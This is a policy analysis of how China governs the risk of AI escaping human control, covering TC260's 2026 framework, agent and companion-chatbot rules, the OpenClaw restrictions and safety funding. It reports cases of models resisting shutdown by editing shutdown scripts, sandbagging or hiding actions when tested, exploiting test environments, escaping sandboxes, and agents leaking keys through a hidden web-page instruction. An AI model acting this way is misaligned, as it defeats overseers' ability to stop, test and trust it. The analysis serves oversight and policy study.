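The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) marks a clear change in tone. It says that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. TC260 released the framework at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week on 14 September 2026. It worked on the framework under CAC guidance with research institutes, companies and specialist agencies, including the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

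The new version still lists a possible escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society. But it also lists some of the behaviour that could lead to such an escape among the faults of today's models, alongside made-up answers and unreliable safety mechanisms. TC260 says a model trying to complete a task may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security controls, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions.

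A box in the text gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on working.
- Others realised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better assessment.
- Models also exploited weaknesses in a test environment to improve their scores, and broke into real systems outside it.

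TC260 concludes that such behaviour raises new questions about whether people can control and interrupt a model, and whether safety tests still work. If a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, a dangerous model could pass a required assessment and its developer could believe it was safe. A rule on loss of control would therefore need more than a bank of test questions. Testers might have to disguise the test, inspect the model's internal workings or watch it over a long task.

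A second box in the framework warns that an agent with a legitimate task could decide on its own to attack a computer system to complete that task, and in a serious case could cause a widespread incident without warning. Wang Lihong of the CAC had given much the same warning on 1 September, two weeks before the framework appeared. Wang's warning imposed no new duty, but the two together suggest that the regulator was taking that summer's incidents seriously.

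The framework's fifth principle is to prevent loss of control. TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. The wording is almost the same as in Xi's July speech in Shanghai, as one would expect if the technical committee took the phrase from him. The committee also promised timely measures against risks to human survival and development. The equivalent principle in 2024 mentioned only national security, the public interest and people's rights.

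Yet the introduction to the principles calls promoting innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务), as the first version did. The same sentence makes preventing and defusing risks the starting point and the goal, and gives development and safety equal weight. Taken literally, these instructions are hard to reconcile, and officials who wanted to delay a dangerous model and companies that wanted to release it could each quote part of the sentence in support. Two years of worsening warnings do not seem to have persuaded the drafters to move innovation from first place.

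TC260 also wants regulators to use "sandbox" supervision to give companies room to make mistakes. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under close supervision and somewhat looser rules. This is unrelated to the sealed computing environments, also called sandboxes, that agents have escaped from. A regulatory sandbox could help regulators learn about a risky product early, but it is meant to get new technology into use.

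### What the guidelines ask, and whether any grade means stop

Version 3.0 has guidelines for model researchers and developers, a separate set of safety management measures, and an appendix on grading risks. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a CCTV report carried by 央广网, companies should, in broad terms, build safety into each stage of a product's life, from design and development to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies behind the framework, told CCTV that the assessment system combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

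The developer guidelines in version 1.0 were more concrete about procedure. TC260 advised developers to test regularly, decide each test's purpose in advance, use sandbox simulations, and write a detailed report with a plan for improvement. It also advised them to make sure they could return a commercial product to an earlier version. A laboratory that followed this advice would be more likely to notice an agent misbehaving. But TC260 did not ask developers to test for self-replication or resistance to shutdown, and it did not specify which test results should prevent a release.

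Chinese officials acknowledged in 2026 that testing was still a weak point. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and weak safety guardrails. These are more familiar problems than an AI that resists its operators. If regulators don't yet have routine tests for guardrails, they are unlikely to have a reliable test for loss of control that they could impose on every developer.

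The framework grades risks by where and how widely people use a system and how capable it is, and matches safety measures to the grade. OhmyNews reports five grades. Press accounts do not describe a grade at which development must halt, and no grade could legally require this because the framework is non-binding. A regulator could still cite a high grade when pressing a company to fix a model or keep it off the market.

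The criteria also suit finished products better than experiments. A hospital system used by thousands of doctors would probably score high on setting and scale. A much more capable model that only 50 researchers can use would score low on scale and perhaps on setting, even though it might be more likely to escape its operators' control. The capability criterion could offset those low scores if officials gave it enough weight.

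### Agents may get the first mandatory standard

The agent policy of May 2026 is the most specific government document on loss of control. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) gives the policy's title as "Implementation Opinions", a form that ministries generally use to set policy, although news reports have called it a set of rules. The policy asks developers to improve their ability to intervene when an agent behaves improperly, and says users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions. These are useful safeguards against loss of control, but "improve" is hard to enforce without a pass-or-fail test for agents.

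The policy promotes agents as much as it restrains them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) calls it highly significant because Beijing had begun to treat agents as future digital infrastructure rather than just another application of language models. Earlier regulation had focused on content, data and the filing of models. Officials have strong reasons to make infrastructure reliable, but they also want to build a lot of it.

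Beijing can act much more forcefully when it has a binding power and wants to use it. Just over two weeks before the policy came out, the foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) takes this as a sign that Beijing regards agents as strategically sensitive. The decision concerned ownership of the technology rather than the ability to control it. No comparable office can order a laboratory to undo a training run on safety grounds.

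In July TC260 added security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). An appendix to Framework 3.0 then set out how to manage an agent throughout its life. OhmyNews compares the approach to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk actions. When an agent is retired, someone cancels its credentials and shuts down anything it left running.

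These precautions would somewhat hinder even a model that tried to evade its operators, since an agent without a password to the payroll system has to find another way in. They would be less reliable against an agent that can discover new software flaws, as in the Hugging Face attack. Because they apply to agents that an organisation has put to work, they give little help to researchers deciding whether to train a successor.

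The planned mandatory standard could turn some of this into law. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard. Nobody outside the drafting process knows how demanding it will be. It might ask only for an activity log, a stop button and a written plan, or it might require independent testers to confirm that a person can interrupt an agent at any point before the product can go on the market. It could well be strict, since the CAC has already written binding requirements for one type of product, humanlike companions. But unless the standard also covers agents that developers use internally, a laboratory could still run an agent that failed testing.

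### Laws that apply more widely

The National People's Congress Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, and promoting the use of AI. This gives regulators a firmer basis for writing AI safety rules, but the article itself places no obligations on developers. The amendment also raised the maximum fines for failing to protect networks, to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases.

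China's incident reporting rules probably cover loss of control of AI when it causes serious damage. Since November 2025, organisations that run computer networks have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, most of them within four hours. If an escaped agent brought down a company's servers or stole a large amount of personal data, the company would probably have to report it, whatever the cause. A laboratory whose agent got out of a sandbox but did no damage might have nothing to report, although a warning would be most useful at that stage. Version 1.0 of the framework also asked providers to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities promptly, but only as guidance.

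Ethics review reaches further into research. Measures that took effect in December 2023 require organisations working in ethically sensitive areas of AI to set up review committees, which can reject projects. Some work, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that endanger people's safety or health, also needs a second review by outside experts. Reviewers are supposed to consider whether algorithms are controllable. Ethics review is probably the closest thing in Chinese law to a power to stop AI research over loss of control, but the measures do not name that hazard, and a committee usually belongs to the organisation whose project it reviews. A general-purpose model might not count as a system for dangerous situations, since its developer can say the model has no particular intended use.

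The National Emergency Response Plan, revised in February 2025, added AI safety to the government's emergency planning, which is good evidence that officials think a serious AI incident is possible. But an emergency plan sets out how government departments should prepare for and respond to disasters, and doesn't require developers to test beforehand whether their models could cause one. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* suggests a threshold for a catastrophic AI incident of at least billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of a separate Chinese plan for natural disasters, and a duty to test that began only then would come much too late.

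A national AI law could fill many of these gaps and give legal force to the supervision system that the Third Plenum called for. China Policy reports that the State Council, in its 2026 legislative plan, called for faster progress on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses. At a UN meeting in August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Research comes before drafting, so a comprehensive law was probably still some way off. The plan's list of separate subjects also suggests that Beijing may pass several laws rather than a single comprehensive one.

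### Training, internal use and public release

Most binding AI-specific requirements take effect when a company offers its model to others. The next table shows what each rule covers.

| Rule | Legal force | Training and internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 generative AI measures | Binding | Only training data for public services | Assessment, registration and reporting of illegal content |
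| 2023 ethics review measures | Binding | Review of sensitive projects | Not the main focus |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | General network security; no AI-specific duty on developers | The same |
| Incident reporting rules | Binding | Serious cyber incidents | Serious cyber incidents |
| May 2026 agent policy | Policy guidance | Asks developers to build in controls | Asks that users keep the final say |
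| Framework 3.0 | Non-binding | Guidelines for research and development | Guidelines for deployment and use |
| Agent safety standard | Mandatory once in force | Not yet known | Likely to apply |

A Chinese laboratory could therefore train its most capable model yet, see it disable a shutdown script in testing, and still use it to write code for the next model. If the model stayed in-house and caused no damage, the laboratory would probably not have to tell the CAC. An ethics committee might object, but only if the laboratory had submitted the project for review. Framework 3.0 warns of self-accelerating improvement, which would probably begin this way, with an unreleased model that nobody has had to register.

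## AI products that Beijing has in fact restricted

In 2026 Chinese officials restricted two popular kinds of AI product. New rules on companion chatbots led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw features from some of China's most widely used apps, and state banks and government offices told staff not to install an AI agent called OpenClaw. Officials were mainly worried about vulnerable users and leaked data, not loss of control, and no laboratory had to delay or shrink a model. But the two cases show what Beijing does when an AI risk worries it enough to act, so we can compare its treatment of frontier training with them.

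### Companion chatbots

ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao are chatbots that let users create characters with a fixed personality and tone. Popular characters on Chinese platforms included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop idols, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Officials feared that people, especially children, would become dependent on these characters and neglect real relationships. The law firm Han Kun noted media reports that extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent.

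The CAC published draft rules on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version on 10 April 2026 together with the NDRC, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They went from draft to final text in three and a half months, compared with about ten for the deepfake rules.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from protecting existing internet controls to addressing wider harms to society. This counts against the idea that Chinese regulators act on AI only for political reasons, though political content still comes first in the final rules' list of prohibited activities.

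The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide sustained emotional interaction. A Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa gives the full text. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous chat. If a user appears to be in danger of suicide, they must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. They must also end the session when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there.

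A company must send the provincial internet regulator a safety assessment when it launches a companion service or adds a companion feature, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the assessment and reject or remove apps that break the rules. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, which is trivial for a company like ByteDance, but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

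The companies acted before the deadline. Tencent withdrew its humanlike agents in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Doubao, which had more than 300 million monthly users, announced on the night of 3 July that its agent feature would close on 15 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen followed the next morning. It planned to disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July.

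This went further than the rules required. Adults could still legally have a virtual girlfriend, and the rules exempt work assistants and study tools that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. The features that ByteDance and Alibaba closed in Doubao and Qwen also let users create tutors and assistants for particular tasks. Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules. They may have found it easier to close everything than to work out which characters were too emotional under the rules.

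Many users were angry. Qwen's users were due to lose access to their old conversations when the feature closed, while Doubao's had until 15 October to export theirs. ByteDance probably lost little, since it stayed in the business and Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), industry observer Liu Dingding suggested that the companies wanted both to comply with the rules and to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects.

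Doubao mentioned only "product function adjustments". Three rivals probably would not have dropped similar features within weeks of each other without the rules, but weak profits may have made the decision easier. Some doubt about the cause remains even with a published rule and a fixed date, so it will be much harder to explain why a laboratory postponed a training run.

Article 3 of the CAC's December 2025 draft called for graded supervision to prevent "abuse and loss of control" (滥用失控). The equivalent article in the final version omits this phrase. The drafters probably meant companion services getting out of hand in a general sense, so the deletion reveals little about their view of frontier AI. The draft's wording does show that officials can use 失控 quite loosely.

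### OpenClaw at state banks and government offices

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent written by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger and released in November 2025. It uses a language model to do tasks for the user, such as clearing an inbox or checking in for a flight, and it needs broad access to the user's files and accounts. This makes it easy to attack. Someone can hide an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow it and reveal the keys stored on the user's computer. China's national computer emergency response team gave this example on 10 March 2026, in an alert that called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*).

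The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning about OpenClaw on 5 February (CGTN, 2026). About five weeks later, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, were telling staff not to install it on office devices, according to unnamed people quoted by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. Some employers also banned it from personal phones that used the company's network, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other employers only required staff to get approval first. Several told staff who had already installed OpenClaw to report it, so that someone could check it and possibly remove it.

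More official advice followed on 11 March, when the industry ministry's database published "six dos and six don'ts" for users, including limiting the agent's exposure to the internet and giving it as few permissions as possible (Caixin, 2026, *Tech Brief (March 12)*). The same day, the central bank urged caution with AI in finance. On 22 March the emergency response team and an industry association released joint guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

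Most of these warnings were about hackers and careless installation. The public security ministry's information security centre came closest to describing loss of control when it warned that agents might act without authorisation, ignore their users' instructions, delete data or take over devices (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). By then, anyone could reach about 23,000 active installations in China over the internet. The centre recommended ordinary precautions, such as letting an agent run only approved commands.

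Bloomberg wrote that Beijing was also concerned about "loss of control" over the technology, but this was the reporters' interpretation. They compared this concern with the Party's earlier campaign against powerful internet companies, which was about political control.

Officials restricted where people could use OpenClaw, including at state banks, but do not seem to have stopped anyone from building on it. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax all offered their own versions. While the central government was issuing its warnings, Shenzhen's Longgang district was consulting the public on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for OpenClaw applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. MiniMax's shares had risen nearly 640 percent in the two months since its listing, partly because of enthusiasm for agents.

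Even this response may have been too slow. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies with "extraordinary speed" but could not keep up with how fast people were adopting agents. Two months after the workplace bans, the CAC and two other agencies issued their general policy on agents.

### Could Beijing restrict frontier training in the same way?

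Officials already have many of the tools they would need to restrict frontier development. Sheehan points out that regulators first used registration, testing and technical standards to control online information, and later adapted them to companion chatbots and agents. They could also adapt them to frontier models. The table compares the companion rules with what similar rules for frontier models might contain, and with what public documents show.

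| Companion rules | Equivalent for a frontier model | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment at launch and at a set number of users | Assessment at a set level of computing power or capability | Proposed in 2024, but with no threshold |
| Service must end when the user asks to leave | Model must stop when its operator orders it to | Guidance only; the planned agent standard may cover it |
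| Company must restrict or suspend a service that poses a serious risk | Laboratory must pause training or internal use after warning signs | No known rule |
| App stores turn away apps without an assessment | Data centres refuse computing time for untested models | No known rule |
| Regulator can order the service to stop | Regulator can order a training run to stop | No known power specific to frontier training |

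The rules in the middle column would be harder to write. People were already using companion chatbots and OpenClaw, so officials could see what the products did, count their users and read complaints about them. A model still in training has no users, so a safety assessment that starts at 100,000 monthly users would not apply to it, however capable it became.

But officials can also seek to restrict models before release. The commerce ministry held a month of talks with companies about limiting foreign access to their models, including unreleased ones, according to Reuters sources cited in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Officials would need more technical skill to judge whether a model was likely to evade its operators, but they could at least have asked the same companies for their test results.

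The lack of a specialised regulator is also only a partial explanation. China had no agency for companion chatbots either, yet five existing bodies, led by the CAC, issued rules for them. Testing a frontier model for deception is harder than checking whether an app has a children's mode, so a new agency might well be necessary, but Beijing could have started building one in 2024, when TC260 first listed loss of control as a risk.

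A more serious difference is that no frontier model has yet escaped and caused a disaster in China. The Hugging Face attack involved an American company's agents, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a sandbox loophole during a cybersecurity test, not in public use. Regulators everywhere find it easier to act when they can point to victims. However, officials restricted OpenClaw without waiting for a disaster, largely because of published software flaws and what an attacker might do with them. One of the few mishaps in Bloomberg's report was an agent that sent hundreds of unwanted messages.

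The restrictions also did little economic harm. ByteDance could move its companion users to another app, and bank employees could go back to handling their own email. A six-month halt to frontier training would leave expensive chips idle and might cause China to lose ground to the United States. The crackdown that began in 2020 did far more harm to technology companies, but it had other aims. The 2026 cases therefore do not show how much economic growth or technological progress Beijing would give up to keep AI under human control.

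Beijing may also have imposed restrictions that outsiders don't know about. The OpenClaw notices were private, and Bloomberg learned of them from employees at several institutions. A private order to a single laboratory would be less likely to leak.

Still, the absence of public action on frontier training is some evidence that officials consider the danger distant or manageable. They took about five weeks to go from a first warning about OpenClaw to bans in sensitive workplaces, and less than seven months to turn draft rules on AI companions into rules in force. Official documents have described loss of control for two years, yet there is no public requirement for laboratories to report dangerous test results. Such a requirement would be a small burden, and one would expect at least that much if officials thought the next training run was as urgent a problem as OpenClaw on a bank's computers.

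In the OpenClaw case, officials protected the state's own computers and left private developers largely free to continue. This suggests that if a Chinese model began to resist its operators, officials might first ban it from banks, ministries and power companies, while its developer went on training the next version.

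## State money for AI capability and for AI safety research

The Chinese state almost certainly spends far more on making AI more capable than on research into keeping it under human control. The size of the gap is unclear because neither kind of spending seems to have a reliable total. State funds often announce much larger sums than they have invested, and most safety research is done in universities and laboratories whose budgets also cover other work. The figures are still useful evidence of priorities, but they are weaker evidence about restraint, because a government can make a laboratory slow down without paying for any research.

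### What the state has promised and what it has invested

The main state fund for AI is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which was approved in January 2025. It buys shares in companies, so the state could get its money back or make a profit, unlike with a research grant. The table compares it with other large funds that work similarly. The amounts come from The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm*, Fortune (2024), and China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) and *Nation's AI industry hailed as economic growth driver* (2025).

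| Fund | Announced size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Third phase of the state chip fund ("Big Fund III"), 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Semiconductors |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund, 2025 | 60.06 billion yuan | AI companies |
| Three regional venture capital guidance funds, 2025 | More than 50 billion yuan each | Technology companies in general |
| Shanghai AI Corporate Venture Capital Fund, 2025 | 3 billion yuan initially | AI companies |

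The combined total of these funds, more than 550 billion yuan, overstates how much of the money is for AI. zhangxinyue (2025), writing on the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that the chip fund supplied the AI fund's entire 60 billion yuan, so the total counts that money twice. Most of the rest is for chips, which also go into phones and cars, or for technology of any kind. Even the AI fund is not aimed mainly at frontier models. According to the South China Morning Post's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025), it is meant for young companies, and zhangxinyue links it to Beijing's growing interest in robots.

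Wang says in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the state has committed "hundreds of billions of yuan" to AI ventures. That may well be right, but such commitments are promises to invest, often over many years.

DeepSeek's first outside funding round illustrates the difference. In May 2026, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) named the chip fund as the lead investor. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), the round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan, including 1 billion from the national AI fund. That was no more than 2 percent of the round and less than 2 percent of the fund's own capital. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, invested 20 billion yuan and Tencent 10 billion. TechCentral.ie says the state fund had originally intended to lead the round.

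Lazarus cites figures from the data company PitchBook, which counted fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. But the total value of Chinese AI deals has been steady at about $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half its 2021 peak. Wang says the share of Chinese venture deals, by value, that included foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. Some of the state's money has probably replaced foreign money, so it may have added less to AI development than the announcements suggest.

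Grants are even harder to total. A national science and technology programme on "next-generation AI" opened its first 2026 funding round in June. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) says applicants have to log in to see the research topics, so an outsider can't easily tell whether any of the money is for research on loss of control.

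The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main funder of basic research, will support nearly 70,000 projects in all fields in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). One of its programmes funds "interpretable and generalizable" AI. The topics in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) include neural networks with built-in geometric symmetry, agents that manage data, and generative models for physics problems. These seem closer to building better models than to controlling dangerous ones, although the word "interpretable" suggests safety research, because interpretability means working out how a model reaches its answers.

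Another NSFC call, in March 2026, was for AI in scientific fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes the individual grants as relatively modest.

State banks also lend to AI companies, and some cities give them vouchers for computing time. Adding these loans and vouchers to the other figures at face value would overstate the state's spending. A loan of 100 million yuan costs the state much less than a grant of the same size if the borrower repays it, and an unused voucher costs nothing. The table also already includes some bank money, because six large state-owned banks helped finance the chip fund.

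### Safety research with little money of its own

A dedicated state budget for AI safety research is hard to find. Even CnAISDA had no visible budget of its own in mid-2025, according to Singer and colleagues.

Private donors have not made up for this. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". One or two of China's 539 billionaires could fund a sizable research field, but the 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, accept government supervision and work under Party leadership. The law makes it easier to give to schools or hospitals than to an independent group with its own views on AI policy. The essay argues that lack of money is a bigger obstacle than lack of concern, and that the government therefore has to take the lead.

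Even so, Chinese researchers are publishing much more on frontier safety than they were three years ago. Concordia AI keeps a count of the papers:

| Period | Papers a month |
|---|---|
| April to December 2023 | About 7 |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| 2024 | About 18 |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Concordia AI's review of 2024 and its earlier report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The last two figures each cover a single month, which may be unusually busy or quiet, and come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI suspected in early 2025 that interest was levelling off, but the monthly count had doubled by June.

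The number of active research groups also grew, from 11 in May 2024 to 24 that December. Concordia AI counts a group if at least one of its researchers has been the main author of three or more frontier safety papers. Most of the new groups were at universities, but the number of company laboratories rose from two to five.

Much of this research is only indirectly connected to loss of control. In 2024 most papers were about alignment or robustness, which includes making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Companies want these things anyway, because customers prefer a chatbot that does what they ask. The number of papers is also a poor measure of safety funding, because a doctoral student can study deception in language models on a general computer science grant not labelled as safety funding. The growth probably reflects researchers' interests more than Beijing's decisions about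 what to support, although most Chinese universities depend on the state.

State-backed laboratories have the same problem of mixed budgets. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a report on Chinese institutions that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes, says the Shanghai AI Lab mainly aims to support the AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs. The lab also developed SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that includes whether AI models will help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It may use the same staff and chips for capability and safety work, so we could not tell from its total budget how much it spends on safety.

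Local governments in Shanghai and Beijing each set up an AI safety laboratory, in July and September 2024. By early 2025, Concordia AI had seen no news of the Shanghai laboratory's activities. The Beijing laboratory, led by Zeng Yi, appears to test Chinese models for safety, according to Singer and colleagues. The laboratories are evidence that local officials thought AI safety deserved an institution, but they do not show how much money officials were willing to spend on it.

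### How much "AI security" money is about loss of control

There seems to be no official figure for how much AI *anquan* money goes to work on loss of control rather than to other uses, such as censorship and data protection, so any percentage would be a guess. The next best evidence is what the main institutions say they are working on.

TC260's priorities for 2026 include the safety of agents, a topic closely related to loss of control. *AI Safety in China #26* lists others, including data security, personal information and humanlike companion services. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July 2026 the authorities were building a new safety benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and made-up answers.

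An industry alliance and a government think tank launched an earlier benchmark in 2024 that tested ethics, data security and content. Concordia AI found that it dealt mostly with ordinary content control. But it also included questions on whether a model showed hostility to humanity or would give out information about hazardous chemicals.

Research on loss of control therefore probably gets a minority of the money. But a list of topics is a poor guide to spending, because one serious study of how agents behave over long tasks could cost more than several banks of political test questions. Some tools also serve more than one purpose. Engineers who build a system to test thousands of answers about Taiwan could later use much of it to test for deception.

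### A rough calculation

It is possible to make a very rough estimate of the gap by comparing the cost of China's safety papers with the national AI fund. This takes four assumptions:

1. Chinese researchers publish between 36 and 57 frontier safety papers a month, or about 430 to 680 a year.
2. Each paper costs 200,000 to 1 million yuan in salaries, computing and overheads. This is a guess. The lower figure might pay for one student for about a year, and the higher one for a small team with a lot of computing time.
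3. The state pays the full cost of every paper.
4. The AI fund invests its 60 billion yuan evenly over five to ten years, or 6 billion to 12 billion a year.

The state would then spend about 90 million to 680 million yuan a year on safety research, or 0.7 to 11 percent of what the AI fund invests. As a share of what the whole chip fund invests, which includes the AI fund's money, that is 0.1 to 2 percent.

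Neither range is reliable enough to quote as China's safety share. The safety estimate is inflated by papers that companies paid for and by many that have little to do with loss of control, but it also leaves out unpublished testing and work on standards. The capability estimate omits research grants, bank loans and most local programmes, but it also counts investments as permanent spending. If the AI fund invests more slowly than assumed, the safety share of its yearly investments would be higher. Still, the two sides would be close to equal only if the errors were large and all in the same direction.

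### Other governments also spend little on safety

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best foreign comparison. Its initial £50 million a year was worth about 490 million yuan at mid-2025 exchange rates, so the 1 billion yuan that the national AI fund put into DeepSeek would have paid for a similar institute for about two years. On the assumptions above, running one would cost between 4 and 8 percent of what the AI fund invests each year. China could clearly afford this, so there must be other reasons it has no such institute, such as rivalry between existing institutions or a lack of urgency.

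But Britain is unusually generous. Singer and colleagues report that the United States committed only $11 million to the international network of AI safety institutes. It had planned to provide $3.8 million of this through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration has since largely dismantled. In Canada, the research organisation CIFAR committed $1 million to a global AI safety initiative (CIFAR, 2026).

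These are individual programmes, so they don't show what share of its AI spending each country devotes to safety, but the sums are small for rich countries. Andrew Yao and his Western co-authors called on large technology companies everywhere to spend more on safety, which suggests they saw low spending as a general problem. A small safety share in China is therefore weak evidence that Beijing cares less about safety than other governments do.

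The bigger difference is in non-state funding. ChinaTalk notes that people in San Francisco, Washington and London can build well-paid careers working on AI risks, partly thanks to private donors. China has few such jobs, so when the state doesn't fund a piece of safety research, someone else is less likely to fund it.

### What a funding ratio can show

If Beijing spent as much on controlling AI as on developing it, that would be strong evidence of concern. Spending less on control is less clear evidence of a lack of concern, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, while researchers can test an existing one with far fewer. A government that cared equally about both would still spend more on development. We could learn more from a change in the ratio over several years than from its level, but nobody has published the figures needed to measure it.

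The state can also restrain laboratories without spending much on safety, because officials can make companies pay. The 2026 rules on AI companions changed what companies offered without requiring a large state research budget. If Beijing ordered laboratories to spend two months testing each new model for deception, that would restrain them even if the state's safety budget stayed close to zero.

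A larger safety budget would not necessarily slow AI development either. If researchers found an inexpensive way to stop agents from exceeding their permissions, banks and factories would probably adopt agents sooner. Companies would then earn more from their models and could afford to train bigger ones. Such research could be very valuable and would make AI development safer, but it would not slow it down.

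State money could restrain a laboratory more directly if it came with conditions. A fund might refuse to pay for more chips until a company had shown that its current model would obey an order to shut down. The national AI fund may have some influence of this kind over DeepSeek. Most outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* relays a report in The Information that the state fund was the only exception, though Reuters could not verify it.

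TMTPost says DeepSeek's funding round was mainly to pay for computing infrastructure, hiring and model development. Fortune (2026) reported that by July DeepSeek was already seeking more money, partly to increase its computing capacity. A company that can raise 49 billion yuan from other investors could also turn down 1 billion from the state if it disliked the conditions.

Officials have more leverage through their power to decide who may invest. Lazarus reports that in late April 2026 the NDRC told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government clearance. The concern was foreign ownership, as it was with Manus, but Beijing could use the same power to block investment in a laboratory that failed a safety test.

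## What Chinese AI companies do about loss of control

Several Chinese AI companies have promised to take frontier risks seriously, and DeepSeek has published a frank account of its agents misbehaving. It is much harder to find a case of a Chinese company delaying or withholding a model because people might lose control of it. The clearest delays and withdrawals followed government rules about what chatbots say and how they treat users.

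### What the companies have promised

The safety pledge of December 2024 came from the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body that works closely with a government think tank. Concordia AI names eight of the 17 signatories: the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and the start-ups 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai). ByteDance and Moonshot are not among the eight but may also have signed.

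The signatories endorsed "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" and more research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots. But the pledge sets no timetable and lets each company decide what is "appropriate". A company could keep this promise by publishing a few papers on agent safety, without delaying its next model.

Z.ai also made a stricter promise in May 2024, when it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Keeping this promise might well require restraint in the sense used here. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Shortly before that summit, Concordia AI still treated how Chinese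 signatories would carry out their commitments as an open question.

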